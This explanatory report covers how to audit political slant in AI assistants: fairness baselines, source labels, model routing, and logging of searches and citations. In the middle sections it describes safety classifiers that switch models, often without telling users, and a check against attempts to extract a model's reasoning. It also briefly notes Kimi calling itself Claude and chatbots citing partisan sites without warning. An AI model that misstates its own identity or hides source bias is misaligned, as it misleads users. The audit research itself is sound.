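| Equal shares | 20% for each group | Too often | Too often |
| Past results | Seats held after the 2019 election | 32 points too high | Too often |
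| Polls | Seats projected four days before the vote | 30 points too high | Too often |
| Media attention | Mentions in about 21,500 news items | 17 points too high | Not too often |

Google's result is convincing because its direction is the same against all four baselines. The verdict on ChatGPT depends on the baseline, since its answers tilt towards the radical right compared with the polls but not compared with the news. The news is a doubtful baseline because in four of the five countries it gave the radical right more attention than the parties' electoral strength would suggest, and an AI system that matched it would reproduce that imbalance.

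Damião and colleagues counted only parties that had seats in the outgoing Parliament, so their method could not have shown that an assistant was leaving out a new party. They also did not score tone, so an article warning against a party counted as a mention of it. They defend this with research suggesting that visibility affects votes whatever the tone. The chatbot results come from few answers by 2024 models. ChatGPT had no web access in the test, so its figures reflect what it had learned in training.

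In the US, Google mentioned the two main parties about equally, which is fair if fairness means equal space. Compared with state polls and the 2020 results, it mentioned Republicans too often. The difference was much larger for issues. Topics that mattered more to Republican voters made up 83% of the issues in Google's results. ChatGPT's mix of issues more closely matched how much each one mattered to voters as a whole.

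That 83% depends on how the researchers labelled the issues. They classed an issue as Republican if a clearly larger share of Republican than Democratic voters called it important in surveys. The economy therefore counted as Republican, although it matters a great deal to voters of both parties. Without the economy, the share falls to 62%, still a majority.

### Why the centre isn't neutral

Treating centrist sources as the fair ones is no substitute for choosing a standard, and two companies that rate American news outlets advise against it. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) explains that an outlet with this rating doesn't predictably tilt left or right but may still leave out important perspectives, and that the rating doesn't measure accuracy. Ad Fontes Media labels the middle of its chart "middle" and not "unbiased" because, as *Is the Media Bias Chart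 biased?* explains, everybody is biased towards something.

A selection of sources can have a lean score of 0 and still leave out some views. Ten centrist articles score 0, and so do five from the left and five from the right. But if all ten centrist articles are about whether the minimum wage should rise by one dollar or two, the reader won't learn that some people want to abolish it and others want to double it. An auditor should therefore report the number of left, right and centre sources along with the score.

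Even a set with one source from each position can produce a slanted answer. Lai and colleagues gave models a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article for each of 1,907 questions. The centrist articles contributed the fewest facts that the researchers' method flagged as slanted, but still contributed some. The models' answers repeated flagged facts from some positions more than from others, and the favoured position changed between generations of models.

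### Labels for outlets and labels for articles

Giving every article its outlet's label is the easiest way to calculate a lean score, but *Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016) shows that it can be misleading. For the study, 749 people rated 10,502 political articles published by 15 US outlets in 2013. About 20% of the *New York Times*'s news articles leaned left, 10% leaned right and 70% were neutral. Ten typical *Times* articles would have a lean score of −0.1, but an auditor who labelled the whole newspaper left-leaning would score them at −1.

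The type of article matters too. On a scale from −1 to +1, Budak and colleagues put Fox News's opinion pieces at 0.28 and its news stories at 0.03. These figures are old, and American news may have become more partisan since, but more recent research also finds a lot of variation within outlets. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx, 2026) used a language model to measure the slant of more than nine million newspaper articles from 2013 to 2018. Among journalists who changed employers, the outlet explained 20% of the variation in slant between articles, the journalist explained 8%, and the tendency of journalists to work for like-minded outlets explained another 7%. Some of the remainder is probably measurement error, but an outlet's label clearly misses most of the variation between articles.

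Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020) warn in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets* that an outlet's leaning may also vary by subject. A newspaper could lean left on immigration and right on wages. Labels don't always measure which side an outlet supports. *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026) assigns each outlet to the political group it mentions most often, so a newspaper that attacked the radical right every day could end up with a radical-right label.

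Labelling each article separately avoids these errors, and the *Media Bias Detector* (2025), a tool for analysing news coverage, works this way. Separate labels can also improve automated labelling. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020) describes a contest in which all the leading systems did best when trained only on hand-labelled articles, without those that had inherited their outlet's label.

Article labels still depend on what the labeller means by bias. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 people and four language models different definitions of political bias and asked them to rate news articles from 1 to 6. Changing the definition moved the people's average rating by at most 0.19 points, while the largest shift for each model was between 0.37 and 0.76 points. Two auditors who use the same model with different definitions could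 therefore give the same ten articles different lean scores, and readers could tell why only if the auditors published their definitions.

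## Testing which model gets the question

Suppose two people ask the same assistant whether the federal minimum wage should rise. The company's strongest model answers one, and a small, cheap model answers the other. The two models may search differently and stress different arguments, and neither person has reason to suspect it. To find out whether this happens, an auditor must check which model answered each question and whether the router sends similar questions to the same model.

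### How routers decide

The simplest routers follow a written rule. A rule might send every question of fewer than 20 words to a small model, or every question that contains code to a model good at programming. An auditor who has the rule can predict each decision without running the system.

Other routers are classifiers, programs that learn from examples how to sort questions. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, put the aim as a formula. The best router R makes this quantity as large as possible:

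λQ(R) − C(R)

The question goes to the model with the highest λQ − C, where Q is the quality of the model's answers, C is their cost, and λ (lambda) is the weight the operator gives to quality. Suppose a small model would answer the minimum wage question with a quality of 6 at a cost of 1, and a large model with a quality of 8 at a cost of 10. If λ is 4, the small model scores higher, 23 to 22. If λ is 5, the large model scores higher, 30 to 29. The operator can therefore move a question from one model to another by changing only λ, which users cannot see.

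The router has to predict quality, since neither model has answered yet. RouteLLM, a family of open-source routers, learns to do this from preference data, which are records of which model's answer was judged better. Its training set contained 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote on answers, and about 120,000 more judged by GPT-4. For each new question, the router estimates the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one, and picks the strong model if the estimate is high enough. On a contested question, voters may prefer the answer they agree with, in which case the router would learn something about their opinions as well as the models' quality.

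Kassem and colleagues tested whether routers respond to question difficulty. Their sets of easy code and arithmetic problems were meant to be simple enough for the weak model to answer as well as the strong one. A router that responded to difficulty would therefore send them to the weak model. The table shows the percentage of each set that went to the strong model.

| Router | Easy code | Easy arithmetic | Writing tasks | Harmful requests |
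|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 100 | 98 | 45 | 8 |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 92 | 100 | 55 | 48 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 32 | 70 | 75 | 69 |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30 | 64 | 70 | 10 |

The three open-source routers sent nearly all the easy code and arithmetic to the strong model, apparently because they recognised the category. Amazon's two commercial routers were much less extreme on code, but they chose between different pairs of models, so the comparison is rough. The writing column is based on only about 20 prompts.

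Sending a hard question to a weak model matters more here than sending an easy sum to an expensive one, which wastes money but does the user no harm. In one of the tests, the router sent most humanities questions and most writing tasks to the weak model. A question about the minimum wage has more in common with those than with code, so a router of this type could well send it to the weak model even though a good answer is hard to write.

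Safety checks use a separate classifier that looks for signs of danger or distress, regardless of how difficult the question is. A positive result overrides the user's or the router's choice of model.

### How ChatGPT's switching has changed

In the system card for GPT-5, the document that describes the model and its safety tests, OpenAI wrote that it trained ChatGPT's router continuously on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. A router that keeps learning can send the same question to different models in different months, so a test of it goes out of date. The model could also depend on how much someone had used ChatGPT, because smaller versions of the models took over once users reached their usage limits.

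On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced another kind of switch in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It promised to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, "regardless of which model a person first selected". By the end of the month users had noticed their conversations changing models, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed a test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Turley described the trigger more broadly, as "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked but, The Decoder reported, did not otherwise notify users.

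On 28 September, the pseudonymous user lex-au (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, traced prompts meant for the automatic version of GPT-5 to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety, which OpenAI had not documented. Lex-au also objected that Turley's wording didn't match the company's earlier announcement. The difference matters to an auditor because a test built around acute distress would miss switches on topics that are merely sensitive.

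On 3 October, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI began sending these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, a faster model it had trained to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. Two people who wrote the same distressed message a week apart could have received answers from different models.

OpenAI has since dropped much of the routing by difficulty. GPT-5.1 still had an automatic mode that routed each query (Willison, *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*). With GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the cheapest plan, who got the fast model by default (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a single model would handle both quick and slow answers for Plus and Pro subscribers (*Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). These users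 now set the amount of thinking with a slider.

Whether ChatGPT still switches models for safety is less clear. The mid-October 2026 version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* included the sentence "ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety," but the late November version did not. OpenAI may have stopped the practice or just shortened the page, and an outsider could find out only by testing. OpenAI still warns organisations on its Enterprise and Edu plans that older models may route requests automatically for safety or for personal finance features.

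ChatGPT still switches models in other cases. For example, it automatically moves subscribers to the $200 Pro plan to a GPT-5.6 model when they use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro. Even the default model is hard to tell from the documentation. The 7 October entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* lists GPT-6 Luna for free users, while the November help page still lists GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Claude's fallbacks

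Anthropic describes its switches in more detail. As of October 2026, automated checks review every request to its models Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. What happens next depends on which check raises the flag:

- If the cybersecurity check flags a request, for instance one to write an attack on a computer system, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may hand over to the older Opus 4.8.
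- If the biology check flags a request about virology, toxicology or molecular design that could serve both good and harmful ends, Opus 5.5 hands over to Opus 5. The same happens with a small set of requests about building advanced language models. Opus 5 itself has no fallback on either subject.
- If a check detects an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request and no other model answers.

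The checks also review everything the model reads, including saved memories, files, web search results and material from connected services, so something the user never typed can trigger a fallback. For example, someone might ask whether governments should fund research that makes viruses more dangerous. The question is political, but a search on it could return technical pages about virology. If a check flagged one of those pages, a different model would answer the question.

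Users see a notice when a switch occurs, and the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. (Anthropic is open about these fallbacks, but in June 2026 it faced a dispute over hidden safeguards in another model, Claude Fable 5.) If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use Claude through its API get no fallback unless they set one up, so an auditor who tests only through the API could miss every switch that ordinary users experience.

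After a fallback, the weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If a user's third message triggers a fallback, for example, the weaker model will also answer a tenth message about the minimum wage. Even if the user switches back, the third message may set off the check again while it remains in the conversation.

### The same question in another kind of English

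A fair router should send two questions with the same meaning to the same model. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, tested whether routers do this when people write in different registers, such as African American English or the English of second-language learners.

Koul built four simple routers, each based on one measure of a text: its length in tokens, the depth of its grammatical structure, its Flesch-Kincaid readability score or its Gunning fog readability score. Each router divided a reference set of standard-English texts into thirds by its measure, then assigned any new text to a weak, middle or strong tier of models depending on which third its score fell in. Because these assignments depended only on the text, Koul could compare the assigned tiers without having any model answer.

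The main test used 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. A smaller control set paired sentences by native speakers with their corrections. Koul also used software to rewrite ordinary factual questions in African American English and Indian English, and kept the 279 that retained their meaning in both. The table gives the results for the length-based router. The net shift is the share of pairs in which the nonstandard version went to a weaker tier, minus the share in which it went to a stronger one.

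| Texts | Pairs | To a weaker tier | To a stronger tier | Net shift to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' sentences | 37,704 | 1,272 | 474 | 2.1% |
| Native speakers' sentences | 988 | 20 | 7 | 1.3% |
| African American English questions | 279 | 68 | 42 | 9.3% |
| Indian English questions | 279 | 101 | 34 | 24.0% |

For learners, the direction is clear but the effect is small, since more than 95% of the pairs stayed in the same tier. The shifts in the last two rows are much larger, probably because the questions are short and nearly uniform in length. The boundaries between tiers therefore lie close together, and a single missing word can move a question across one.

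Koul also attributes the shift to missing words. Learners often leave out function words such as articles and prepositions. African American English can drop an auxiliary verb, turning "when did X air" into "when X air". These omissions shorten the question without changing its meaning, and the router treats shorter questions as simpler.

The other three routers did not share this bias. On the learners' sentences they tended to err the other way, because mistakes and missing punctuation can make a text score as more complex. The Flesch-Kincaid router moved 1,147 of the learners' versions to a weaker tier and 2,194 to a stronger one, a net shift of 2.8% in the learners' favour. The study's finding of bias against people who write nonstandard English therefore applies to routers that go by length, not to routers in general.

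Koul then checked whether the shifts made answers worse, using two small Llama models for the lower tiers and Claude Opus for the top one. On the African American English questions, accuracy was 43.0% with the tiers the router assigned and 42.3% with the tiers the standard-English versions would have received. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The models' difficulty with these registers mattered far more. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of the standard-English questions correctly, compared with 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English.

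So the routing did not detectably reduce quality, at least on short factual questions. Koul suggests repeating the test with questions that vary more in length. The test also used simulated routers rather than any company's product. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's router listed complexity as one factor but did not explain how the router measured it.

### Running the test on a real product

The same design works on a deployed assistant, with some precautions that a simulation doesn't need.

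1. Write pairs of questions that differ in one feature, such as dialect, emotional wording or length. Have someone else confirm that both versions ask the same thing. Koul gave this job to Claude Opus, which rejected 20 of 299 questions. Since Claude Opus was also the top tier in Koul's accuracy test, an auditor would do better to choose a judge that isn't among the models being tested.
2. Start a new conversation for every question, with the same account settings and with memory off. Send the two versions close together and vary which goes first, so that a usage limit doesn't always affect the same version. Turn web search off for this part of the test, since dialect may also affect what a retriever finds and search results can trigger fallbacks.
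3. Record the name of the model that answered, from the product's label or the data sent with the response.
4. Send some questions twice without changing anything. If identical questions also go to different models, the auditor needs to know how often.
5. Count the pairs in which the two versions went to different models, and in which direction, then apply a sign test.

A *sign test* leaves out the pairs that went to the same model. If the wording makes no difference, each remaining pair is as likely to have moved down as up. If 10 pairs moved, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 down and 1 up, in either direction, is 22 in 1,024, or about 2%. Most researchers would accept that as evidence of a real difference. For 8 down and 2 up, the probability is about 11%, which most wouldn't accept. In Koul's main test 1,746 pairs moved, so about 873 would be expected to move each way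 by chance, give or take 21. The actual figure was 1,272, which differs from 873 by 19 times that margin.

An auditor needs more pairs than these small examples suggest. In Koul's main test, fewer than 5% of pairs moved, so it would take over 200 pairs to get 10 that did. If the proportions matched Koul's, an auditor would need roughly 800 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result, so a 50-pair test that finds no significant difference is very weak evidence that a router is fair.

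The model's name is usually easy to record when the product displays it, as Claude does. Developers' logs can also identify the model. In February 2026, a programmer who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed that it had become slower and felt different, so they turned on logging and found "gpt-5.2" in the model field, according to the forum post *Ask HN* (2026).

Asking the assistant to name its model works less well. Kimi, a chatbot made by the Chinese AI company Moonshot, has introduced itself as Claude. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) connects this with imitation and with *distillation*, which means training one model on another's output. A model trained on Claude's answers may also learn to call itself Claude.

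### When there is no label to trust

If a product gives no label, or the auditor doubts the label, the remaining method is to compare outputs. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the product and to a reference copy of the model that supposedly runs it, then checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model.

The arithmetic is easy for prompts with one-word answers. Suppose the auditor asks each system 100 times to pick heads or tails, and the reference model picks heads 80 times and the product 50 times. If both had the same underlying rate, the two counts would typically differ by about 7, so a gap of 30 is very unlikely to be chance. For longer answers, the auditor can measure how much the two sets differ in vocabulary or length, then shuffle all the answers into two random groups and measure again. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference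 as large as the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be chance.

A difference of this kind could also come from a hidden system prompt, an update or a different randomness setting, so it doesn't prove that another model answered. To reduce this ambiguity, the reference copy needs settings as close to the product's as possible. Finding no difference is inconclusive too, because a few substitutions among thousands of ordinary answers would barely affect the totals. To find them, the auditor would have to separately test each kind of request that seems likely to trigger a switch.

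On 10 September 2026, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers under the Kimi name. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) describes the allegations in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Over ten days, Anthropic counted nearly 300,000 such requests from 5,380 accounts that it considered fraudulent. Most of these requests went to its Opus models. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding. It also alleged that Moonshot had kept at least some of the exchanges to train its own models, and it accused another Chinese company, DeepSeek, of similar forwarding.

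Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* records that China's Commerce Ministry rejected American accusations that Chinese companies distilled US models. The ministry's statement was about training, and the ministry did not address the forwarding of live requests in it.

The evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot and holds the account records. Those records could show that the requests arrived, but linking the accounts to Moonshot takes further evidence. The total number of Kimi requests is also missing, so the 300,000 requests could be a large or tiny share of Kimi's traffic.

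An outside auditor would find the allegation hard to check by comparing outputs. If Moonshot publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for the relevant version of Kimi, the auditor can run that model privately and compare it with the online service. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had already accused Moonshot of collecting over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in an earlier distillation campaign. If that is true, Kimi itself may write rather like Claude, so an answer that resembles Claude's wouldn't show which model wrote it. Moonshot's server logs would be much better evidence. 林 advises companies that buy AI services to ask suppliers which firms process their requests and when the service switches models.

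### From a different model to a different viewpoint

A switch between models matters for viewpoints only if the models would have given different answers. Neither Koul nor Kassem and colleagues measured this. Koul recorded tiers and correct answers, and Kassem and colleagues looked at which model got the question and whether harmful requests succeeded. Their results show that wording and subject can affect which model gets the question, but not whether a reader would then see different arguments about the minimum wage.

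There is reason to suspect that some answers would change if a different model got the question. Lai and colleagues found that the position models favour can change from one generation to the next, and a fallback from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 replaces a newer model with an older one. OpenAI moved emotional conversations to other models because it expected them to respond better, though supporting someone in distress is very different from taking a position on wages.

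An auditor can estimate the likely size of the effect by multiplying the net share of questions that move by the gap between the models. Suppose the strong model's sources on the minimum wage have an average lean score 0.3 higher than the weak model's (an invented figure). Routing would then shift the group's average score by only about 0.006 with Koul's 2.1% for learners, and by about 0.07 with the 24% for Indian English. But anyone whose question moved would get the full difference of 0.3, so some people could receive a noticeably different answer even if the average shift is small.

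Measuring the gap first makes sense because it takes less work. The auditor can put the minimum wage question to each model in the pool 50 times with the same search settings, then compare the sources and arguments in the answers. An auditor who can't tell the models apart this way can skip the 800 pairs for that question.

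## Recording what deployed systems look up and cite

Two models' answers about the minimum wage can start to diverge before either model opens a page, because one searched for effects on jobs and the other for effects on poverty. An auditor who saves only the answers will see that they differ, but not why.

### From one question to several searches

Suppose an assistant turns the minimum wage question into four queries, on job losses, prices, small businesses and poverty. If the search engine returns ten results for each, the assistant has 30 results about the drawbacks of a rise and 10 about its main benefit before it has ranked or rejected anything. The list of queries creates this imbalance, even though the assistant had no instruction to favour opponents of a rise and the retriever may have found excellent matches for every query.

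Searching in rounds, as ChatGPT does, can make this worse. The first results supply names, figures and phrases for the next queries, so an article about restaurant closures may lead to a search for more restaurant closures. The system may not run a second search about poverty because little in the first results suggested one.

*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) describes writing searches as, in effect, a model's first editorial decision. A newspaper editor makes a similar choice when assigning stories. If no reporter goes to the food bank, the paper won't carry a story from there, however fairly the editor treats the articles that come in.

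What an assistant looks up can matter even when it favours no party. When asked about an election, an assistant can look up who is ahead or what the candidates want to do. Both sets of pages could have a lean score of 0, but polls would help someone predict the result, while the candidates' plans would help them decide how to vote.

### How to keep the record

The questions have to stay the same from day to day, down to the punctuation, because even small edits can change the sources. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, such as by turning "what is" into "what's" or adding a question mark. They scored how closely the lists of sources matched from 0 to 1, giving more weight to agreement near the top. For AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, two runs of an identical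 query scored 0.69 on average, while an original and its edited version scored 0.49. Ordinary Google results were steadier, at 0.86 and 0.74 respectively. The device matters too, since switching between a phone and a desktop computer changed the Overviews' sources much more than switching between New Jersey and Texas.

Auditors also need to repeat identical questions, because the sources can change from one run to the next. Grossman and colleagues found that two runs of the same query overlapped by 78% for ordinary results, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the earlier measure of overlap (shared sources divided by all the different sources in both lists). If half of Gemini's sources change between Monday and Tuesday, the cause may therefore be this variation between runs rather than the day's news. An auditor who asks several times each day can distinguish the two by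 comparing the overlap within a day with the overlap between days.

For each answer, the auditor saves:

- the queries, word for word and in order
- the pages found, with their rank and excerpt
- the pages the system opened, if the trace lists them
- the pages cited, and where in the answer each link appears
- the answer itself, with the model's name, the time, the language, the location and the device
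- a copy of every cited page, since its owner may change it the next day

The queries are the easiest item to forget, although it was through them that users caught Grok looking for Musk's posts.

Researchers can automate queries if they check the results against what a person would see. Grossman and colleagues used a service that collects Google's results automatically, then ran 100 of the queries by hand in a signed-in browser. The manual results matched the automatic ones about as closely as two automatic runs matched each other. Chatbots need a separate check because a developer's interface may lack the app's instructions or fallbacks. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, avoided this problem by submitting all 712 queries through the public interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

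The record soon becomes too big to read. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an audit of 63 races in the US midterm elections that covers 151,872 answers from seven AI products. Those answers contain 1,571,181 citations, about ten each. With that many citations, an auditor can't have people label every article and will probably have to label whole sites, despite the errors that site-level labels introduce.

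### Five models and 35 Senate races

Miyazaki and Thompson recorded what five leading models searched for, found and cited before the US Senate elections of November 2026. Every day from 17 October to 3 November, they asked each model the same simple question about each of the 35 races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five a day for each model and race. The question was open-ended so that each model had to select the information a voter needs, such as how to vote, where the candidates stand or who is ahead in the polls.

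The models went looking for different things, and each had a news outlet that it used more than any other:

| Model | What it searched for | News outlet it used most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Mostly the candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | AP |
| Claude | Polls in 30% of answers, candidates' positions in 6% | Yahoo |
| Gemini | Mostly the candidates' positions, hardly ever polls | PBS |
| Grok | Candidates, key issues and how to vote | *The New York Times* |

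Claude's 30% could arise in different ways. If Claude looked up polls in about 30% of its answers on every race, whether a voter heard about them would depend on chance. If it always looked them up for the ten or so closest races and never for the others, it would depend on where the voter lived. Each model gave about 90 answers per race, which is enough to tell these patterns apart.

The citations differed as much as the searches. About a quarter of GPT's were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's were to news. It also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never government or campaign sites. GPT's sources are better for finding a registration deadline but weaker on a candidate's record, because a campaign site is a good place to read the candidate's promises but a poor source of criticism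 of them. Citing both candidates' sites would give each side equal space, but the voter would still be reading what each campaign wrote to promote its own candidate.

Some models also cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that combines polls. Betting odds reflect traders' guesses about who will win the race, not how voters say they intend to vote.

Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. Grossman and colleagues found a much higher overlap, 46%, between two runs of Gemini. They used an older model and different questions, but the gap is so wide that chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Some of the gap may be superficial, because Yahoo republishes articles from AP and other outlets. GPT and Claude could retrieve the same AP report at two addresses and appear to have no sources in common.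 An auditor who has saved copies of the pages can check for this by comparing their text.

Which outlets a model cites most can also depend on which publishers let it use their pages. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited, including *The New York Times*, Reuters, CNN, the BBC and NPR. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, the crawler setting that lets a site keep its pages out of Gemini's answers. PBS was not among them. If the same publishers were still blocking it in October 2026, Gemini favoured PBS partly because those other outlets were unavailable. AI Overviews can still use sites that block Google-Extended, but they cited those sites less often than ordinary Google results did. The study doesn't establish why.

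The study has 15,750 answers, but they all respond to 35 versions of one question, so the large total can make the findings seem to apply more widely than they do. Repeating the question makes the figures for it more precise, but doesn't show what Claude would look up if a voter asked which candidate was more likely to bring down rents.

### The leaning of cited news

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) covers 24,069 real conversations from March to May 2025 on a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI search systems. The answers came from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models and contained 366,087 citations, only 9% of which were to news outlets.

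Yang labeled the outlets using data on more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to US voter records. Scores range from −1 for an outlet shared only by Democrats to +1 for one shared only by Republicans. Outlets below −0.33 count as left-leaning, and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. The table shows the results as shares of each provider's news citations, along with lean scores calculated from those shares.

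| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Lean score | Share going to the 20 most cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | −0.14 | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | −0.26 | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | −0.22 | 28.5% |

Right-leaning outlets are almost absent, and Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. All three providers fail if the standard is equal space for each side. But most citations went to outlets in the centre band, and most questions were about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, where a left-leaning outlet may have nothing political to add. An ordinary news search might have scored much the same. Yang mentions an earlier study by Jaidka and Furniturewala in which an AI search tool was slightly less left-leaning than Google News.

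The labels are based on who shares an outlet's links, not on what the outlet publishes, so some are odd. PBS counts as left-leaning, while CNN, *The Guardian* and the Chinese portal Sohu count as centre. The Russian news site rbc.ru also counts as left-leaning, which probably reflects the views of a few American Twitter users more than the site's place in Russian politics.

OpenAI's news citations were also unusually concentrated, with 22.8% going to Reuters and 12.2% to AP. Both are news agencies with a reputation for plain reporting, which helps explain why OpenAI has the mildest lean score of the three.

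Models from the same provider cited very similar mixes of outlets, scoring 0.82 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Models from different providers scored 0.11 to 0.58. This suggests that the mix depends on something a provider's models share, which could be the search supplier, the ranking or the training methods. Yang accepts that an outside study like this can't separate the effects of how queries are written, what the search returns and which results are cited. To begin separating them, an auditor would need saved searches and result lists like those in the Senate study.

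### AI Overviews beside ordinary results

Google's AI Overviews can be compared directly with its ordinary results, because both appear on the same page for the same query. How much they overlap depends heavily on the measure used. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that the Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results. Those 6,412 shared pages made up only 27% of everything the Overviews cited, and 20% of all distinct pages across both sets. Grossman and colleagues applied the last of these measures to a broad mix of queries and found an average of 18%.

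In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu and Iqbal (2026) issued 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in spring 2026. About 70% of the sites that the Overviews cited also appeared on the first page of results. That figure is so much higher partly because they counted sites rather than individual pages. An Overview and the ordinary results can link to different articles in the same newspaper, such as one on jobs and one on poverty. The raw counts would let readers calculate whichever measure they need.

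Studies disagree on whether Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search results. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 11,372 real search queries in 2024 and 2025, with the location set to as many as 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million results. They took their labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for political leaning and reliability. Compared with ordinary results, Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources, more centrist and right-leaning ones, and more low-credibility ones, a category that included medium ratings. Xu and Iqbal instead found that Overviews cited more credible sites than the results beside them. Grossman and colleagues, who tested questions about US politicians, found only a small difference between Overviews and ordinary results. Among rated sources, 11.4% of those in Overviews had a medium or low rating, against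 10.6% for ordinary results and 15.0% for Gemini.

These results may all be right about their own samples. The queries differ, Google may have changed the system between 2025 and spring 2026, and trending topics tend to attract more professional news coverage than old trivia questions do. The finding on political leaning is also consistent with Yang, because an AI system can cite far more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets and still lean less to the left than ordinary search does.

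A more basic difficulty is that many of the sources had no label:

| Study | Sources in question | Basis of the labels | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, leaning | News citations | Who shares the outlet on Twitter | 98.6% |
| Yang, quality | News citations | Ratings combined from several organisations | 80.8% |
| Aral and colleagues | Sources in AI Overviews | Media Bias/Fact Check | 18.7% |
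| Aral and colleagues | Ordinary results | Media Bias/Fact Check | 20.8% |
| Grossman and colleagues, credibility | Sources on politicians | Media Bias/Fact Check | About half |

The 98.6% covers only news citations, so it can't be compared directly with the much lower 18.7%. Those same citations make up about 9% of all 366,087. The rest include company sites and social media, where a restaurant owner's post can argue against a higher minimum wage as forcefully as a newspaper article can.

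The fewer sources have labels, the further a lean score could be from the true score for the whole set. If the labelled sources score −0.2 and all the unlabelled ones lean fully to one side, the true score would be −0.21 or −0.18 with 98.6% labelled, and −0.85 or +0.78 with 18.7% labelled. The truth is unlikely to be near either extreme, because many of the unlabelled sites probably have no political leaning. But a lean score based on a fifth of the sources describes only that fifth, so the auditor should publish the labelled share next to the score.

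### Partisan sites that look like local news

Site labels work best when an auditor is looking for a few known sites. On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of how often chatbots cite partisan sites that present themselves as local newspapers. NewsGuard gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site and only one identified a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). About one answer in 13 (7.7%) named no source in its text except a partisan site.

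The missing warning is the strongest finding. Two sites in Alaska show why readers need more than a site's name. The organisation American Independent Media is behind *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. A reader who saw either name in an answer would have no reason to suspect who was behind the site, and might well confuse *The Alaska Independent* with the *Juneau Independent*, an unconnected newspaper that reported on both sites.

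NewsGuard's prompts involved those particular sites, so the 48.2% figure is not an estimate for election questions in general. The differences between chatbots also rest on small numbers. If each chatbot gave 24 answers, as the total implies, ChatGPT cited one of the sites in 17, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the gap between ChatGPT and Claude could easily be due to chance.

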